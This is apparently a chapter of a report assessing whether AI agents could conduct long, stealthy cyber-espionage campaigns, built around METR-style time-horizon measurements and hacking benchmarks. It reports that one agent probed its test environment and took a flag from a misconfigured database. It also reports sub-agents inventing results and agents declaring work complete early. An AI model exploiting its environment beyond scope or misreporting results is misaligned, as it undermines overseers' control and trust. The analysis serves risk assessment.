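Some agents in the university test stopped far too early. Codex signalled that it had finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept reporting flaws throughout the time they had. ARTEMIS ran for longer because its scaffold split the work into sessions, summarised progress and resumed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents far more time. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days to answer each, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help, including finding and fixing faults in rented computers, but the graders gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

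The agents could check their remaining time and money at any point, yet both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The agents were also bad at judging when to give up on an approach. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments that couldn't have shown whether the approaches worked. It then spent most of the remaining time arguing that no solution existed. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, but they responded by adding caveats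 instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to one outside AI reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The study's design may explain some of this, because the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure. The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose as a possible bias. Even so, the early stopping matches what Lin and colleagues saw in a quite different task.

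An intruder who stops too early misses the campaign's goal, but continuing too long gives defenders more chances to notice. The research agents had a deadline and a budget to guide them, but a group keeping access in case of a future crisis has no deadline.

### Keeping a goal for days or months

In the Zero Energy runs, the best models showed that they can pursue one goal for more than 40 hours. Other agents have needed a lot of support to keep going for that long. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that ran for tens of hours but became less active after the first few hours, often repeating themselves without making progress. They also frequently ended their turn as if they had finished. The researchers restarted them every hour, telling them to update their notes five minutes beforehand, and set up an automatic message asking them not to stop. Some of these agents were given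 only the word "Begin" as an instruction, so they had less reason to continue than an agent with a target.

The number of steps seems to matter more than the amount of text a model has to remember. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks of five lengths and found that success fell as if each step had a fixed chance of failure. Limiting how much earlier text the models could see made the decline steeper. Mittal concludes that any agent must collapse if the task is long enough, but an agent that repairs its mistakes, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, may last much longer than a fixed chance of failure per step would predict.

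There is much less evidence about work that lasts months. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes one software project in which people worked with AI for months, over many sessions. The most serious failures were of memory, not reasoning. When the software condensed its record of earlier work, it kept the plan but often lost the reasons for it, and the AI proposed work that someone had already done. Notes also went out of date without warning. In an intrusion, for example, an agent that found a year-old note to avoid a certain server, but didn't know the reason, could decide that the note no longer applied.

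OpenAI has tried to reduce the first of these problems. In its coding software, GPT-6 Astra can keep running notes and search its earlier work instead of depending on one repeatedly shortened summary. This should help an agent recover a reason it has forgotten, but the agent can't learn from these records that someone has since replaced the server.

Long tasks don't necessarily require judgement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. Epoch estimates that the hardest would take a human engineer weeks to months. Success on them would show that a model can sustain a very large project, but the original program defines the goal, much as a flag does.

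A campaign also gives its operators time to learn about the target. Epoch AI tests whether models learn from experience by having each one play a complicated board game eight times for practice and twice for a score. When the test came out, practice didn't improve the models' play. Epoch reports that, starting with GPT-6 Astra, the best models have on average beaten the median human score. The score alone doesn't show whether they have become better at learning or just better at the game.

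### Waiting and holding back

No public test appears to measure whether an agent can wait without acting, or refrain from an action that would put its access at risk. A less prominent test of either skill may exist. Both are among the six skills in the table, and Volt Typhoon's campaign depended heavily on them. There is at least indirect evidence for the other four skills, but none of it comes from an intrusion lasting months.

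A program can easily stay silent for a set time, as the SolarWinds backdoor did for two weeks, but staying ready to act through a long period when almost nothing happens is harder. The closest test of this is *MerchantBench* (2026), in which eight models and human operators ran an online shop in a simulation covering about a year. Some of the models gradually did less and failed to follow up on decisions whose results arrived later.

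On day 282, one model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrongly concluded that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in the shop, although 83 days remained, and detected the error only after day 285 had passed. An agent waiting for a crisis could make a similar mistake if it lost track of what it was waiting for. But running a shop rewards activity, whereas an intruder is often right to do nothing. The simulated days also passed quickly, so the agents didn't really have to wait.

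Holding back requires an agent to notice an opportunity and decide that it isn't worth the risk. A test that penalised agents for triggering alerts would measure part of this, but the agent would risk only one run, while an intruder in a real campaign could lose years of access through a careless action.

Wiz Research and Irregular describe an agent that ran out of ideas for attacking its target and began to explore the test environment itself. A configuration error had left a database open there, and the agent took the flag from it. The researchers fixed the error and observed that real attackers would consider such behaviour fair game. It might well help an extortion gang, but a spy who needs to stay hidden is likely to be noticed if they try everything that happens to be open. The agent had no reason to be careful, so the episode doesn't show whether it could have been.

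### People at the decision points

Agents may not need to do all of this themselves. In the documented espionage cases, people still chose the targets and approved important steps, so full autonomy may be the wrong standard for judging what AI adds to a campaign. Wiz Research and Irregular conclude from their tests that the best approach for now is for humans to direct the work and AI to carry it out.

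Lin and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They tried five levels of hint for each flaw, with up to two hours per attempt. It found every flaw at least once and succeeded in 8 of the 20 attempts. They infer that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising what was promising than doing the technical work. But the people who wrote the hints already knew what the flaws were, while someone directing a real campaign would often have to guess.

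The research projects also suggest that a little human judgement could have helped. The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave every criticism similar weight. Someone experienced in the field could probably have pointed out the most damaging one within minutes.

Checking for false findings takes more of people's time. Nearly half of the reports from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were wrong. Checking is manageable when there are 11 reports, but it could occupy a whole team when there are thousands. Models can do some of this checking. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a sub-agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The supervising agent had been told to double-check results and caught all five.

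Restraint is the hardest kind of judgement for a person to supply on an agent's behalf. An agent can leave occasional decisions to a person, such as choosing a victim or ending an operation, but almost any command could expose an intruder. If a person approved every command, the operation would lose most of the speed that makes agents attractive. An agent that asked for approval only when an action seemed risky would first have to recognise the risk.

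An intelligence service that already has experienced operators could therefore get a lot of use out of AI agents with poor judgement. It would still need someone who understood each target well enough to direct the agents, which would limit how many long campaigns it could run at once.

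## Whether task-length measures can reach campaign length

Some researchers place very different tasks on one scale, according to the time a skilled person would need for each, and track how far along it AI models have got. They have warned against using the scale to estimate how far models are from a campaign of many months, partly because the best models have already reached the end of it. Such an estimate would relate a 12-hour puzzle to a campaign by assuming that the length of the tasks models can manage keeps doubling.

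### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the non-profit that tests AI on software tasks, introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR began with 170 tasks and expanded the set to 228 in January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers.

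METR first estimates how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

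Next, METR runs the model on every task in six separate attempts, each with a limit on tokens and time, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff look for cheating before they accept the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For tasks that take people a time t, the model's chance of success p follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how much each doubling of task length lowers the odds. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right side equals zero, and the 80% horizon is the t at which it equals 1.39, the natural logarithm of four-to-one odds.

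As an invented example, take a model with a β of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The model's 80% horizon is only 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. But it still completes almost a quarter of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon.

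### Labour replaced, not running time

The time horizon of AI models is "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" at a 50% success rate. One of the paper's main authors gave this definition in a note for METR about nine months after the paper appeared, to correct the common belief that the horizon is how long an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. GPT-6 Astra spent a median of 42.6 hours taking over the Zero Energy network, but the relevant figure for its horizon would be how long a human expert needed to do the same thing.

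A 50% horizon also doesn't mean a model has an even chance of succeeding at each task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed step would therefore sometimes help an attacker a lot and sometimes not at all.

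METR's definition of a task matters even more for long campaigns. METR counts a task as long only if the work can't easily be split into independent pieces, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time.

By that definition, the five years that Volt Typhoon spent in some networks don't automatically count as a five-year task. A visit to renew old credentials might be a short task that the operators repeated. But choosing what to do on that visit could be part of a much longer task if it depended on what they had learned over the previous years. Published accounts rarely show how much one visit depended on another.

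The human times come from people who are new to the problem, whom METR compares to a new employee or a freelance contractor. This makes it hard to give a single length to any task in the middle of a campaign, because an operator who has spent a year in the network would need less time than a newcomer.

### Horizons for hacking

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-funded hobby project, applied METR's method to hacking. It combined five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take seconds to a Cybench challenge that took the fastest team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every 5 months.

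Peters is a software engineer and had no professional hackers to time, so most of the human times were AI-assisted estimates. Only Cybench's 40 tasks had times from real contests. About two thirds of the 552 tasks were terminal commands that took four minutes or less. Each model had only one attempt at each task.

At the time, METR's software tasks gave a horizon of about an hour, ten times as long. Peters suggests that the human completion times explain part of the difference, because elite contest teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired. When people finish a task faster, it counts as a shorter task, so a model that can do it is credited with a shorter horizon. Peters also thinks hacking may really be harder for models, since one wrong step can ruin an attack with little indication of what went wrong.

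In a later note, Peters pointed out that all the study's longer tasks came from CTF contests. Peters planned with Jack Payne to include flaws in real software, repeat every attempt several times and pay a security expert to estimate task lengths. Peters also defended the basic idea, arguing that a policymaker can understand a six-minute task much more easily than a benchmark score.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, carried out a similar study in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per attempt and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The larger token budget therefore lengthened the horizon about as much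 as ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling rate.

AISI measures an 80% horizon on its narrow suite of CTF-style tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Its staff timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

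| Study | Success rate | Limit per attempt | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF tasks | 6 minutes, best models | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

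The horizons in this table are not comparable. The best horizon rose from 6 minutes in Peters's study to 3.1 hours among the models Lyptus tested, which date from about eight months later. That is about five doublings, which would take two years or more at either study's rate. Unless progress was far faster than both studies found, most of the jump must come from differences in the tasks, the human times and the limits on each attempt.

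The doubling times agree much better, partly because a consistent error in the human times doesn't affect them. If every task really takes people twice as long as researchers think, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. AISI also recalculated its doubling time leaving out one model at a time, and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software.

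This agreement is good evidence that models have improved quickly at self-contained technical tasks, but it doesn't show how they have improved at the rest of a campaign. METR found that horizons differ between kinds of work. For example, horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Nobody appears to have published a horizon for staying hidden or choosing whom to spy on, and there is no reason to expect either to match the horizon for CTF challenges.

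### Where the scale ends

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model completes every task in a test, a horizon just beyond the longest task fits the results about as well as a horizon ten times longer.

AISI's narrow suite is now very close to this point. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost never fail the six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI has only a few measured human times for those six. It can still calculate a horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and that limit makes the horizons understate what the models can do.

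Cyber ranges contain longer attacks, but AISI had only two when it made these estimates and considered that too few to include. It has since built harder ranges. But fitting a curve requires many tasks of different lengths, and a single range can take months to build.

METR has the same problem on its own tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured how long people took for only five of them. The larger set narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR's Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it soon widened again with the next model.

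| Model and task set | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original 170 tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, expanded 228 tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, expanded 228 tasks | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR calculates these intervals by drawing tasks at random from its set, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times. When a model fails at only a few long tasks, a draw that leaves them out can produce a very long horizon. This is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 54 hours above the estimate, while the lower limit is less than 7 hours below it.

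When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The results have also become more sensitive to how they are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in how METR fitted the curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

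Statisticians have also questioned the straight line in METR's formula. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumed. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

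Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result is mainly a problem for extending the scale to longer tasks. If AI difficulty stops tracking human time over a range of tasks that take a few minutes, it could do so again somewhere beyond 16 hours, and METR's current tasks would not show it. They recommend checking the relationship again whenever someone adds longer tasks or tries the method in a new field.

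METR has begun to add longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

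In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks concern AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about espionage, but they suggest that a single horizon can't describe a model that is excellent at one long task and useless at another.

### Timing people for months

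Researchers could in principle keep lengthening tasks to the length of a campaign. The main obstacle is timing humans on the same tasks for comparison. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, and according to Nguyen and Fithian it typically has about four people attempt each task. Replacing its 31 longest tasks with month-long ones would take 124 months of skilled labour, or more than ten years of one person's work, even if everyone finished.

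METR leaves out failed attempts when it measures how long tasks take people, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. It says that counting a failed attempt as evidence that a task takes longer would increase the measured lengths. Leaving out failures makes a modest difference for tasks that take an afternoon, but it could make a large difference for month-long tasks, because more people would probably give up.

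Experts can estimate how long a task would take instead of doing it, and both METR and AISI already rely on such estimates for most of their long tasks. METR's analysis found that random errors in the times made little difference to the trend. But Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, has pointed out that if experts consistently misjudge long tasks in particular, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. Someone estimating a year-long intrusion would have even less to go on, since few people have run one and the agencies that employ them don't publish how long the work took.

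Intruders also spend part of a campaign waiting, which requires no labour and so does not count towards a time horizon. A long, quiet intrusion might therefore look well within the reach of current models, even though their horizons were measured on tasks that involved no waiting.

Most human projects that last for months involve other people, whereas all of METR's tasks are self-contained. METR's note leaves open what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no feedback at all. METR has no tasks in which the model works with a person over several exchanges, so its data can't distinguish between these two meanings. The distinction matters in practice for state campaigns, because in the known cases people kept choosing the targets and approving the important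 steps.

AISI now tests models without live internet access, which further limits how closely its tests can resemble a real operation.

### Extending the trend to a month

METR's 2025 paper extended its trend to month-long tasks. Horizons had been doubling every six to seven months, and at that rate they would reach one month in 2030. The note for METR still describes this date and the doubling rate as the paper's two most important numbers.

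Progress has since been faster. On the expanded task set, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The original set gave 165 days for models released since 2023. The new tasks account for some of the apparent speedup. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper.

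In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. The website AI Productivity reports that Cotra now expects horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, but also thinks that at this length "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down".

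A month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller tasks, many of which agents could do at the same time. An agent that can break the project up may finish it without having a one-month time horizon. Some parts of an intrusion campaign can also be split up, such as searching many victims' mailboxes, but others have to happen in order. The SolarWinds intruders had to put a backdoor in a software update and wait for customers to install it before they could choose which of those customers to pursue.

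The METR note also urges caution about extrapolating to months or years, even though its author helped write the paper that did so. METR never defined exactly which tasks its set is meant to represent, so two reasonable people could choose different month-long tasks and get quite different trends. Forecasts that assume the doubling time will shrink are even more fragile. In a well-known model by the AI Futures Project, changing one assumption about how it shrinks moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

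Naam (2026) is a harsher critic and thinks the horizons are already far too long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs on real work inside the two companies. Naam estimates METR-style 80% horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon for the same models inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

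The gap was larger for the best models available on September 1, 2026. Naam's method gives them an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the companies' estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes.

The 26.7 hours is an estimate that depends on converting one index into another, not a METR measurement, so the conversion could account for part of the gap. Naam also discusses the objections that the index may be a poor choice and that some tasks may have been impossible. It is still hard to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold entirely by these problems. The gap also fits METR's findings that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it.

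METR gives a further reason to expect such a gap. AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can mark, so tests marked the same way resemble that training. CTF challenges are a clear example, since a flag is either right or wrong. Much less of a campaign can be marked this way, although the individual break-ins within it give an agent quick and reliable feedback.

### Ord's constant failure rate

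The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Ord supposes that an agent has the same chance of fatal failure in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive substance decays. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Every other horizon can also be calculated from the 50% horizon with the formula. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, and 99% only on tasks of less than nine minutes.

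High reliability matters most to an intruder who can't afford a mistake, such as a spy with one chance at a ministry.

Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early results fairly well. It is hard to distinguish from the logistic curve for tasks near a model's 50% horizon, but the two diverge widely on much longer tasks. The table illustrates this for a hypothetical agent with a ten-hour horizon, again using a β of 0.6 in the logistic column.

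| Human time for the task | Success under Ord's formula | Success under the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 88% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 13% | 28% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 12% |

At 100 hours, one curve describes an agent that almost never succeeds, and the other describes one that succeeds about once in eight attempts. That difference is very large for an attacker who can make ten attempts. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the reliability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would fall, so we can't tell from its results which curve fits those models better.

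Mittal's experiments, in which every step seemed to carry a fixed chance of failure, support Ord's formula. But the formula does not allow for an agent repairing its mistakes, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy. Ord noted that people in METR's data did better on long tasks than the formula predicts, and thought this might be because they can correct earlier errors. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is also hard to reconcile with the formula, since a constant failure rate would make a 30-minute task much harder than a 2-minute one.

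Nobody can yet properly test the predicted figure of one seventieth. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible because of errors, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Even METR's 80% horizons depend partly on results from very hard tasks. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so improving on those tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon even if its results on easy tasks haven't changed.

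### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a French AI risk management non-profit, avoids needing a month-long test by dividing attacks into stages. In 2025 it published nine models of cyber risk, each describing one kind of attack as a series of steps based on MITRE's ATT&CK. For the important steps, experts estimated how help from an AI with a particular benchmark score would change an attacker's chance of success. The scores came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a test built on flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

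The experts also estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much harm they do. SaferAI then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to estimate the overall risk and its uncertainty. Language models playing the part of experts supplied some of the estimates.

SaferAI assigns separate numbers to adoption and harm instead of treating a high benchmark score as a danger in itself, which answers one of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's complaints about benchmarks. A reader who disagrees with a number can see where it entered the calculation and try another.

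The method still depends on what the benchmarks measure. Cybench barely tests persistence or stealth, so an expert has to guess how a model that is good at puzzles would perform at those stages. Cybench is also close to saturation, even though the strongest models still differ greatly on longer attacks. Experts can draw on many past cases when making estimates for short, common crimes, but there is no published case of a year-long intrusion run mostly by AI.
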